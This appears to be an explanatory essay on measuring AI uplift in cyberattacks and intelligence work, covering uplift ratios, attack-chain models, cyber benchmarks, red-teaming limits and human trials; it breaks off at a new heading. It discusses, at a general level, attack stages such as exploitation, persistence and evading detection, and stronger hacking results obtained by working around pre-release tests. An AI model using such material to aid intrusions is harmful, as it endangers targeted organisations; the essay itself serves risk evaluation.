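# From explaining a vulnerability to exploiting it: how AI's operational uplift in cyber and intelligence work is assessed

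## What separates knowing about a flaw from using it

Operational uplift is how much better people achieve a real objective with an AI model than with the means they already had. In computer security, the objective might be to break into a company's network and steal its customer records. In intelligence work, it might be to answer a question about a foreign government from thousands of pages of reports. AI companies, government institutes and research organisations try to measure operational uplift because they have to decide who may use a new model and with what restrictions. They can most easily measure capability, meaning what a model can do in a test, alone or with tools, but a model that does well in a test may still provide little uplift. For example, it may explain a software flaw perfectly and make little difference to someone trying to exploit it.

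Researchers were already breaking the question into parts when models could do very little hacking. In *Hacking with AI*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, Hamin and Scott (2024) examined a cyberattack phase by phase and considered which kinds of attacker a model could help. This approach is still a good way to see where an explanation stops being useful.

### One flaw, six steps

A hypothetical regional freight company runs its customer portal on a web server with a known vulnerability. NIST, the US standards institute, defines *vulnerability* in its glossary as a weakness in a system, its procedures or its implementation that someone could exploit. The server's maker has issued an update, but the company has not installed it. Someone who wants the customer records for extortion asks a model about the flaw and gets a correct account of which versions have it, what goes wrong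 inside the software and how serious it is. This person is the operator, the one who directs an attack or an intelligence task and uses its results.

Much of that answer was already public. A published flaw has an identifier, called a CVE number. Its record must include a description and at least one public reference, according to *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, the guide by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to its catalogue of flaws that attackers use. A zero-day, which is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, has no record to look up, so a model that found one would give the operator information that no search engine could.

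The operator now needs a target within reach. The explanation includes a product name and a range of version numbers, but somebody still has to find out that this freight company runs one of those versions and that its server faces the internet with no other protection in front of it. Both facts are specific to this company and could change from week to week.

The next step is an exploit, the code or procedure that uses the vulnerability. A good explanation of the vulnerability helps a lot here because it narrows down where in the software the mistake lies. But the code has to work against the real server, and plausible code often does not. *Introducing the 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, 2026) counted more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 of the flaws numbered in 2025. Coverage had risen 16.5% in a year, partly because of AI-generated demonstration code, much of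 which Condon calls "non-functional or outright fake". Even working demonstration code falls well short of an attack, and CISA does not count scanning, security research or a proof of concept as active exploitation.

Suppose the exploit works and the operator briefly controls the web server. A foothold is access that lasts, for instance after the server restarts or an administrator installs the update. The explanation of the original flaw doesn't help the operator keep access. A model could describe in general how intruders do this, but the operator would have to adapt that description to the accounts and software on this machine. The server may also be a honeypot, a decoy system that defenders set up to be attacked. CISA classifies attacks on honeypots as attempted exploitation, not successful exploitation.

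Staying undetected depends on what the freight company's monitoring records and whether anyone reads the alerts, and the operator cannot look up either. More automation can make staying hidden harder. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it run commands and act on the results over many steps, and it works fast. CyberScoop reported that the threat analyst John Hultquist doubts spies will always want that speed if it makes their operations easier to detect.

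The customer records probably sit on a different machine. The web server's flaw hardly matters for reaching them, because the operator now has to work out the layout of a network that no public document describes and change plans whenever something fails.

The operator then has to use the stolen files. An extortionist must work out which of perhaps forty thousand files would hurt the company, make a credible threat and collect the money. An intelligence service with the same files would want to know whether they contain anything that answers its question, and whether that information is true. A model that reads and summarises quickly could help more here than at most of the earlier steps, though even an accurate summary doesn't establish how far to trust the file itself.

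An attack chain is the whole sequence from first contact with a target to the attacker's objective. Few flaws are ever used in one. VulnCheck (2026), the firm behind Condon's figures, put the number of newly published flaws in 2025 at more than 48,000. So roughly a fifth of them had some exploit code, and attackers were known to have used about 1% by the end of the year. The pattern has held as AI tools have found more flaws. Garrity (2026) calculated in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 came to 1.4% of the number newly published. Of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI help, attackers had used 14.

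Attackers need only a few good flaws and can ignore the rest, so these percentages don't measure how hard flaws are to exploit. When attackers do want a flaw, they move quickly. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a directive to federal agencies, put the share of known flaws ever used by attackers below 4%, but attackers were using 42% of those on the day of disclosure. They also don't depend on public code. By Condon's count, a third of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

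### Two formulas

Researchers write uplift either as a difference or as a ratio:

Uplift = P(success with model) − P(success with existing means)

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes the harmful capability uplift ratio as a standard safety measure. The ratio compares how well people do with the model to how well they do without AI. A value of 1 means the model made no difference, and a value of 5 means people did five times as well with it. The group without AI keeps its search engine, documentation and ordinary software, because a real attacker would have them.

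Both formulas can mislead when the baseline is close to zero. Suppose that one in a thousand novices, meaning participants without training in the task, succeeds unaided and one in a hundred succeeds with a model. U is 10, which makes the model's effect look large, but the difference is 0.9 percentage points, which makes it look negligible. If trained people go from 40% to 60%, U is only 1.5, but the difference is 20 points. Neither number is enough to rank the two cases, because the number of added successes also depends on how many people try. With a hundred people in each group, the model adds about one success among the novices and twenty among the trained. With a hundred thousand novices, it adds nine hundred.

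When the baseline is zero, the ratio has no finite value, so Vaccaro and colleagues set it to infinity and treat it as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has turned someone incapable into a threat. That is reasonable, but a zero in a small trial is weak evidence that the true success rate is zero. If none of twenty people in a control group succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. One lucky success in the other group would then be enough to raise the flag.

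Two laboratory trials in biology, where researchers have tested uplift more often, show how much a few people can change the ratio in a small trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports on 153 novices who attempted a set of laboratory tasks. Of those with a model, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The ratio of 0.79 would suggest that the models made people about a fifth less likely to succeed, but in groups of this size the difference is about four people against five. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten beginners attempted a procedure with bacteria. Three of the five with a model finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without, so U was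 3, but one more success in the control group would have halved it.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also point out that a trial cannot detect uplift if the task is so easy that most of the control group can finish it. They therefore want tasks that almost nobody completes unaided. That is reasonable, but the ratio is least stable when so few people in the control group succeed, so a report should give both formulas and the raw counts.

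The meaning of an uplift ratio also depends on how performance is measured. Vaccaro and colleagues collected published ratios between 0.94 and 2.5, most of them from biological or chemical threat studies in which graders marked written plans or answers. A plan that earns twice the marks is not necessarily twice as likely to work. Danger thresholds can also be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for setting its threshold at "material uplift" without specifying how much uplift is material.

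### Where in the chain the help falls

A simplified version of the freight company's case has four steps, each with an invented success rate: finding a reachable target (0.8), getting an exploit to work (0.5), moving through the network unnoticed to the records (0.2) and turning the records into money (0.5). The operation succeeds only if every step does, so its overall success rate is the product of the four rates.

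| What the model changes | Calculation | Overall success | Difference | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 4% | – | – |
| Step one becomes perfect | 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 5% | 1 point | 1.25 |
| Step three rises to 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 16% | 12 points | 4 |
| Steps one, two and four become perfect | 1.0 × 1.0 × 0.2 × 1.0 | 20% | 16 points | 5 |

Imperfect help with the hardest step quadruples the operator's success rate, while perfect help with finding targets barely raises it, because the operator was already good at that. In the last row, the model does three of the four steps flawlessly, and the operator still fails four times out of five.

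Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, may be a real case where AI helps with a step that wasn't holding attackers back. Language models write fluent emails, and researchers expected a surge in phishing after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, looked for one and found that the FBI's complaint centre had recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023. An industry group had recorded a sudden drop after March of that year, which it attributed to the closure of a free service for registering web addresses. If losing free addresses caused the drop, writing the emails was probably never the bottleneck. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt the tools, and figures from 2023 don't show what happened later.

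If the table's four rates were measured separately, multiplying them is correct only when the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. In practice, the steps tend to succeed against the same companies, since a company that neglects its updates probably neglects other things. Suppose step three works only against the worst-run fifth of companies, and step four works against half of all companies, including every one of that fifth. Each step has the same rate as before, but the chain now succeeds 8% of the time instead of 4%.

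Analysts can avoid this problem by estimating each step's success rate given that the earlier steps worked. Multiplying the rates is then exact. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) had experts estimate each step given success at the one before. The paper also distinguishes efficacy uplift (a better chance that an attack succeeds) from volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (larger or better defended victims). The four-step table covers only efficacy uplift.

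Conditional rates are hard to estimate accurately. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiplied estimated rates for the phases of a break-in at a large company and got 0.084. They also had a test result for the same quantity. One model completed six of ten attempted attacks on a simulated network, a rate of 0.60, or about seven times the estimate. The simulation fixed the initial way in beforehand, but removing that phase from the estimate raises it only to about 0.14. Anterola and colleagues leave the discrepancy as an open question, and it is a reason for caution about any single figure presented confidently for a whole attack chain.

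### From a test score to uplift

Several things separate a model's score from an operator's success, and the most basic is the difference between recall and execution. Romero-Severson and colleagues distinguish knowledge-based uplift from what they call "real uplift", a gain in practical skill. Advice can be sound in general but useless for a particular machine. In an early version of their trial set-up, ChatGPT repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on laboratory equipment that had no red button.

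Tests also leave out steps. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, acknowledges that its capture-the-flag challenges did not cover keeping access, finding new flaws at scale or attacking well-protected real targets. In these challenges, a player hacks a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A high score is mainly evidence about step two of the four-step chain.

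How much a model helps also depends on the user's skill. Professional evaluators are good at elicitation, which means getting a model to do its best work, because they know what to ask for and can recognise a wrong answer. A novice may be unable to do either, so a score obtained by specialists can overstate how much the model would help a beginner.

A score also lacks a baseline. A model gains a mark for correctly explaining the flaw in the freight company's server, even though the operator could have read the same thing in the public record. Red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw harmful output from a model, has the same weakness. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that these exercises end once harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely compare it with what a motivated person could do using ordinary web search.

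Safeguards such as refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules limit what people can get from a model. In a randomised trial of cyberattack tasks, half the participants with AI met refusals (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Testing a model with its safeguards off shows what it could do for someone who gets past them, which is more than an ordinary user gets.

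Finally, defenders respond to attacks, but in most tests nobody notices odd traffic, disconnects the server or changes the passwords. Defenders also have models, and Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that a test of attack alone leaves out what those models do for the defence.

Tests can understate uplift as well as overstate it, because people outside the test may have better tools or more computing time. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, used up to eight hours on one high-end AI chip to improve a hacking agent. Its performance on a set of capture-the-flag challenges rose by more than 40% over its starting level, with no outside help. An attacker with money at stake could use far more computing time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions outside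 groups that reportedly got stronger hacking performance from some models than pre-release tests had measured, by building better software around them.

The same report also raises the possibility that a model working alone could fail at something a person could easily fix. This is a reason to doubt the claim in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that strong challenge scores are "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of real-world uplift. They are plainly not sufficient, but they may not be necessary either. If a model gets stuck at a point where any operator would know what to do, the two together may succeed where the model alone scored zero.

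Trials with people can also understate uplift, because their results go out of date. Nearly all the participants in the earlier trial, who mostly used models from 2025, failed to solve certain challenges. When Sperisen and colleagues gave those challenges to agents available in April 2026, the agents solved each one in under an hour.

### The kinds of evidence

Evaluators draw on five kinds of evidence, ranging roughly from the cheapest and most artificial to the most realistic. Researchers have less control as the evidence gets closer to a real operation.

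A question set tests a model on questions with known answers, and evaluators count how many it gets right. This takes little time and gives results that others can repeat. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) uses question sets to measure "theoretical knowledge" and keeps them separate from practical challenges and expert red teaming. Question sets measure recall, and if the questions were in the model's training data, the score may reflect only memory of the test.

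A single challenge requires a working result. This group includes capture-the-flag exercises and BountyBench, a set of forty real vulnerabilities that a model has to detect, exploit or patch. A model can't pass such a test by bluffing, so a success is much better evidence of skill than a correct answer is. But somebody has already chosen the target, limited the scope of the problem and usually made sure that a solution exists. The freight company's attacker would have to manage these things alone.

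A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model or a person can attempt a whole attack chain, so early mistakes affect later steps. Anterola and colleagues consider a 32-step range the best public stand-in for the autonomous attacks that worry AI companies. Because it tests models without a human operator, it doesn't directly measure how much a model would improve a person's performance.

Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people by comparing those who have it with similar people who do not, ideally assigned at random. Vaccaro and colleagues also want a third condition in which the model works alone. Without it, researchers can't tell whether the participants contributed anything or just passed on the model's output. They also want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because missing a dangerous model is worse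 than raising a false alarm. Few published trials are close to that size.

Trials also measure the later steps of a chain poorly. If only a handful of participants get past step two, the trial provides almost no evidence about step three, where help would matter most in the freight company's case. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest dividing the task into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed the previous one. They also insist on naming the attacker and the objective in advance, because what counts as uplift for a lone amateur may be irrelevant to a well-equipped team.

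The last kind of evidence comes from observed operations. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched 832 accounts from Anthropic's investigations of AI-assisted attackers to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Such operations involve real targets and defenders who fight back, which no test fully reproduces. But investigators see only the attackers they catch. They may also learn that a break-in succeeded with a model's help, but without a control group they cannot tell whether the same people would have succeeded without it.

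## Tests of explanation: question sets and a reverse-engineering experiment

Question sets are the cheapest of the five kinds of evidence to produce. Several studies have checked whether doing well on the questions is associated with doing well on practical tasks, both for models alone and for people using models.

### How question sets work

Most sets are multiple choice. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,668 four-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. For WMDP-Cyber, the computer-security part, the writers considered what an attacker would need to know at each stage of an attack. They emphasised finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, which they thought was often the hardest stage. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Because the set is public, the writers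 avoided the most dangerous knowledge and tested closely related knowledge, such as the components of a cyberweapon.

*The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (2025) quotes a harmless question of this kind about local authentication, in which a machine checks a user's password itself instead of consulting a central server. The model has to say which additional measure would make such a system more secure. Suppose the options were a second login factor, a shared administrator account, shorter passwords and a longer screen timeout. The model picks a letter, and a script compares it with the answer key without assessing the reasoning. The paper found that models met or approached expert level on 276 of 345 areas of knowledge, but no model reached 80% on local authentication, which is odd for such an elementary subject. Ambiguous wording may be part of the reason, since an administrator could sensibly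 recommend several extra measures.

Blind guessing earns 25% on a four-choice test. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its expected score *s* is:

s = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4, so k = (s − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

The three open models that Li and colleagues tested in early 2024 scored 44%, 50% and 52% on WMDP-Cyber. By this formula, the best score corresponds to knowledge of about 36% of the answers. The correction is rough because real models also make educated guesses, but it shows that a score of 52% could require knowledge of well under half the answers. These scores are now out of date. In February 2025, Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues reported in *OCCULT* that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, had correctly answered more than 90% of a different set of attack questions, the first model they had seen do so.

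OCCULT is a testing framework from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation that also maintains ATT&CK, a numbered catalogue of attackers' techniques. According to Cybersecurity News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats*, one of the framework's multiple-choice tests covers 44 techniques with 30 questions and varies the questions' details at random. This makes memorised answers less useful. Kouremetis and colleagues also had models act as attackers in a simulated network, where newer versions of two open model families did markedly better than older ones. This is better evidence than the 90% score for their conclusion that the risk had grown.

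Other sets test the handling of threat intelligence, meaning information about attackers and their methods. CTIBench is a common choice. As *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) describes it, a model has to match published flaws to standard categories of weakness, predict how severe they are, pick out attackers' techniques from a report and name the group or malware behind an incident. Some tasks have a single correct answer. Others produce a list, and evaluators usually score lists with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's items that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct items that the model found):

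F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a report describes three techniques and the model lists four, two of them correct. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57. F1 counts a missed technique and an invented one as similar mistakes. For an analyst they may be very different, because an invented technique could send a team looking for an intrusion that never happened.

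The format also makes the task easier than the real one. The prompt printed in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) includes the full list of technique numbers, so the model only has to match the text to the list. The model must also end its answer with a line in an exact format, and it could lose the marks by getting that line wrong even if it analysed the text perfectly. Questions about which group was behind an incident have another problem, because the answer key treats the attribution as a fact when it was originally an analyst's judgement.

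AthenaBench, a successor to CTIBench, keeps drawing new items from live databases, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. CyberMetric, a set of about 10,000 questions, is cheaper to make because software generates the questions from standards, books and research papers, as *RedSage* (2026) explains. But a question taken straight from a document mostly tests whether the model has learned that document's contents.

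### What a high score supports

Li and colleagues argued that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The argument about low scores has weakened since 2024, because an agent with a web browser can look up what the model doesn't know. High scores still support the limited claim that the model can answer factual questions an operator would otherwise have to research.

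AI models were once much better at answering questions about hacking than at doing it. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 87.8% of multiple-choice questions drawn from hacking competitions but solved only 19.5% of actual challenges when it could not retrieve outside information.

The difference between the two figures doesn't mean much, because each percentage depends on how hard its test is. Harder questions or easier challenges would shrink the gap without any change in the model. A better check is whether models that do well on questions also do well on challenges. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports the results needed for this check, for four models given the same question sets and the same hacking challenges from a collection called Cybench.

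| Model | CyberMetric | SecEval | CTIBench, multiple choice | CTIBench, classifying flaws | Average of the four | Cybench challenges solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias0 | 88% | 78% | 75% | 74% | 79% | 14% |
| alias1 | 89% | 72% | 73% | 74% | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 73% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 71% | 67% | 63% | 72% | 10% |

The four models' scores on the questions would not have predicted how many Cybench challenges each one solved. GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B are almost level on the questions, but GPT-5 solved nearly three times as many challenges. alias0 has the best average on the questions but solved fewer than half as many challenges as alias1. CyberMetric is the least informative question set, because all four models scored within two points of each other. The comparison is small, since Cybench has fewer than forty challenges and GPT-5's lead over Qwen3-32B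 is only six or seven of them.

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias0 and alias1, so they have a reason to emphasise practical tests on which alias1 does well. Their summary that models score 70–89% on knowledge but 20–50% on execution also slightly oversimplifies their results, in which GPT-5 completed 60% of the cyber-range challenges. Neither point affects the mismatch between the columns, which counts against one of their own products.

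These models date from 2025, and practical performance has improved a lot since, as Sperisen and colleagues found with agents from April 2026. The low figures in the last column are therefore weak evidence of how well current models perform. But question sets have not become more useful. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities, describes existing benchmarks as becoming saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the tests no longer separate them. Benchmarks of exploit development, such as *ExploitBench* (2026), test practical skill more directly.

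Threat intelligence shows a similar mismatch. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) turned multiple-choice questions into concrete situations, such as a suspicious log entry that the model had to connect to a technique, and found that leading models still fell short. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) is modeled on the work of real analysts, who sort incoming articles, search for more and draft a report. According to the review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), the *CyberThreat-Eval* results contradict the assumption that scores on structured tests predict performance on open-ended work.

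### Forty-eight people and two programs

All these tests leave out the person who reads the explanation. *Decompiling the Synergy*, which Basque, Doria and colleagues presented in February 2026 at NDSS, a security research conference, focuses on that person. It studies reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled file, or binary, without the source code. Defenders do this to understand malware, and both attackers and defenders do it to find vulnerabilities.

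The researchers first surveyed 153 practitioners who had used language models for this work. About two thirds found the models occasionally beneficial, a quarter found them highly beneficial and 7% found them unhelpful. The most common use, reported by 64%, was summarising a function, a block of code that does a particular job. Only 17% had used a model to look for vulnerabilities. Respondents complained of misleading answers and of superficial explanations of large or heavily mathematical code.

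The researchers recruited participants for an experiment from these respondents, mainly choosing people who had already used models for reverse engineering. They analysed results from 48 participants, half of whom described themselves as novices and half as experts. The novices already had an average of two years of reverse-engineering experience, compared with six for the experts. Together, the participants spent 109 hours on the tasks and consulted a model 1,517 times.

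Each participant worked on two specially written programs: a server with its own communication protocol and an encrypted file manager. Each program had 26 functions and a deliberate weakness that would let someone read a protected file. The software switched off the AI features for one of the two, chosen at random. With the features on, participants could right-click on a function to get a summary, better names for its variables or a list of possible vulnerabilities. They could also type questions into a chat box. The models were from the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 generation.

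Participants could read the code but not run it, and the researchers told them to describe how to obtain the protected text instead of obtaining it. The experiment therefore measured how well they understood an exploit, without requiring them to produce a working one.

Two researchers independently marked every description out of 8. Seven points came from a checklist, with one point for each item the participant had recognised, and the eighth was for a fully correct solution. The two markers gave identical marks for 82 of the 96 descriptions. To take account of speed, the researchers then calculated:

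Understanding rate = score ÷ minutes spent

Novices averaged 0.04 points a minute without a model and 0.07 with one, a rise of about 98% when calculated from unrounded figures. The difference between novices with a model and experts was no longer statistically significant, whether or not the experts had one. Experts improved only marginally with a model, and that change wasn't significant either.

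Basque and colleagues describe this as novices reaching expert-level rates of understanding. The novices' gain is evidence of uplift, because the experiment randomly assigned which program each person would tackle with a model. The claim that they reached expert level is harder to defend. With 24 people in each group, the experiment could easily miss a moderate difference, so finding none doesn't show that the groups are equal.

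The measure can also mislead by favoring speed. Someone who scores 2 out of 8 in 20 minutes and stops has a rate of 0.10 points per minute, which is higher than the 0.08 of someone who scores 6 in 75 minutes and is much closer to a solution. Over the whole experiment, with and without models, novices averaged 3.8 points on the server and 2.5 on the file manager, and most were far from a complete solution.

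Five of the fourteen checklist items across the two programs were the names of standard algorithms, such as a common encryption method. Models named functions of this kind correctly 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people, but had no advantage on other functions. A novice could therefore gain several points by passing on a model's correct identifications without understanding how the parts of the program fitted together.

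Individual results also varied widely around the averages. When the researchers ranked everyone by their rate with a model, the top ten contained five novices and five experts, and the bottom ten contained nine novices and one expert. A few novices did very well with a model, while others made almost no progress.

The ten most successful participants queried the model less than the ten least successful, averaging 29 queries compared with 37. They asked fewer questions about each function, and most of them asked on their first visit instead of returning to the model later. Participants who named more functions and variables themselves also tended to understand more, but names supplied by the model had no such association. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes the analyst commit to an idea about what the code does. This is plausible, though people who already understand a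 program will also find it easier to name its parts.

Experts had less to gain because the model mainly saved them work they could already do quickly. With a model, they spent much less time on several standard algorithms but more than three times as long on two custom functions. Their total understanding barely changed. Many of them still rated the AI features as useful, which is a reason not to treat users' own reports as a measure of uplift.

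### Why false alarms did so much harm

Vulnerability detection was the worst use of the models. Participants who asked for it more often tended to understand less of the program. Causation could partly run the other way, since someone who is stuck may be more likely to ask the model where the flaw is. The evidence is also limited, because participants used the feature only 34 times.

Three participants reported a memory-handling flaw in the server that did not exist, each after a model had suggested it. All three spent more than twice the average time on the functions concerned. No participant working without a model reported a nonexistent vulnerability. Mistakes in general were no more common with a model, as misunderstandings appeared in ten descriptions written with one and ten written without.

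A false alarm takes a lot of work to dismiss because the analyst has to follow every route by which data could reach the suspect code and show that none of them triggers a flaw. Confirming a real flaw requires finding only one way to trigger it. The participants couldn't run the program to check, so they had to rule out false alarms by reading the code.

Even a fairly accurate detector can waste most of an analyst's time if flaws are rare. Suppose that two of a program's 26 functions contain a flaw, and that a model flags both, along with a quarter of the sound ones. The analyst gets eight warnings, six of them false. If each false warning takes fifteen minutes to dismiss, the analyst loses an hour and a half, longer than the average participant spent on a whole program. One novice in the study concluded that they were "better off searching for the vulnerability myself".

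This result is more dated than the others. Models have improved, and an agent that can run the program can test its own suggestions and discard those that fail, so false alarms do much less harm. The mechanism remains relevant, particularly for a novice who cannot tell good suggestions from bad ones or quickly test them.

### A competition with the opposite result

In the NeuroGrid competition, by contrast, experienced teams gained most from AI, while weak teams did worse with it. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises and sells training, organised the competition, and 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents took part.

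Part of the difference may come from who entered. Basque and colleagues randomly assigned when each person had a model, but the NeuroGrid teams chose for themselves whether to use an agent. A team that can build a good hacking agent probably has strong members who would have done well without it, so comparing that team with an average human-only team credits the agent with some of the members' skill. Matching teams by experience would help, but it would not remove differences in motivation or preparation time. Selection may also explain the poor results of weak teams, since some of them may have entered mainly to try out an agent and put little work into the competition.

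The tools also differed. In the reverse-engineering study, a model explained a function when the participant clicked on it, and the participant did everything else. A team using an agent has to set it up, give it a sensible goal, notice when it is pursuing a hopeless idea and decide when to take over. Experienced people do all of this better; a weak team may let an agent spend hours on an approach that an expert would have abandoned after ten minutes. The chat tool may therefore have made up for a lack of expertise, while experts may have gained more from agents.

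The scoring also differed. A competition awards points for solved challenges, whereas the reverse-engineering study gave credit for partial understanding. Novices could improve greatly on partial understanding without solving any more challenges. Experts had less room to improve on a test that gave points for recognising standard algorithms.

Hack The Box sells training, so it has a commercial interest in finding that AI helps skilled people most. The result may still be right, but it would be more convincing if someone with nothing to sell repeated the comparison with random assignment. The closest study so far is RAND's randomised trial of cyberattack tasks, in which Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained more.

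### Two biology trials

The clearest contrast between answering questions and doing practical work comes from two biology trials published in 2026, which tested novices with models from the same generation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on questions and programming tasks that could be completed on a computer. The laboratory trial described earlier found no such gain, with 5.2% of novices completing the workflow with a model and 6.6% without.

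The figure of 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, since Zhang and colleagues label its interval of 2.63 to 6.87 an odds-ratio interval. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and they rise faster than the success rate. Average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of roughly 3.4 and a difference of 12 percentage points. That is still a large effect, though assisted novices got most answers wrong.

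Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets with an expert baseline. On a test of practical virology knowledge, for example, novices with models scored 28%, against 22% for the experts and 5% for unassisted novices. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, almost twice the score of novices with access to models. About 83% of the assisted novices tried to verify the models' answers, and some probably rejected correct ones. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions on which assisted novices beat every model. But a few participants had found its questions posted online in full, so this is weak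 evidence that the novices added anything.

For a long virology design problem, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, and novices with a model lost their advantage, scoring 53% against 58% for unassisted novices. A required part of the instructions was missing, which makes the result less reliable, but it suggests that on other tasks much of the benefit came from finding the right information.

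Participants in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* had to do more than find information. They worked in a laboratory for eight weeks with goals but no instructions. They had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones and carry out the procedures by hand. The main measure counted only participants who completed three demanding tasks.

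Participants with models did better on some of the work. When growing cells, 69% of those with a model succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of participants with models than without reached 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

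In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials. Participants with a model first requested materials sooner than those without one, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants without a model became more convinced that one would have helped them, while those with a model became less convinced.

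The laboratory trial was smaller than it needed to be. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish, but the actual rates were far lower. The trial could have missed a modest benefit, but probably not one as large as the ratio of 3.4 found in the computer-based trial, because the 95% interval for the ratio on its main measure runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

| | Computer-based trial | Laboratory trial |
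|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Questions, programming and design problems | Physical procedures over eight weeks |
| Participants | 10 from non-science backgrounds and 47 with science backgrounds who could program | 153 people, mostly undergraduates, half of them in biological fields |
| Models | Mainly mid-2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | The same generation, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added late in the trial |
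| Safeguards | Left on, though 90% of assisted participants showed no difficulty with them | Safety filters off |
| Main measure | Accuracy on each task | Completion of three linked tasks |

Better models cannot explain the contrast, because the laboratory participants had access to models at least as good. The participants' experience differed more, since some in the computer-based trial had already worked on evaluating or prompting language models, whereas the laboratory group got four hours of training. The measures differed most, because a small improvement in each of three linked tasks can go undetected when very few people finish all three, while a test of separate questions records every improvement.

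Hacking lies somewhere between the two trials. Like the laboratory participants, an intruder has to carry out a long sequence of steps in which early mistakes matter. But an agent can run the commands itself, and no step requires manual skill, so the part of the laboratory gap that came from lack of such skill should be much smaller in a cyberattack. The part that came from novices acting on wrong answers could remain, unless the agent notices the error first.

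## Tests of summary: AI help for intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysis requires even less manual skill than hacking. Analysts read, compare accounts, judge what is probably true and write it down. Language models are good at reading and writing, so they could plausibly help a lot. Unlike intruders, who soon find out whether an exploit worked, analysts may wait years to learn whether a judgement was right, or never learn. Researchers therefore have trouble defining success, which they must do before they can measure a model's effect on it.

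### Where summary sits in the intelligence cycle

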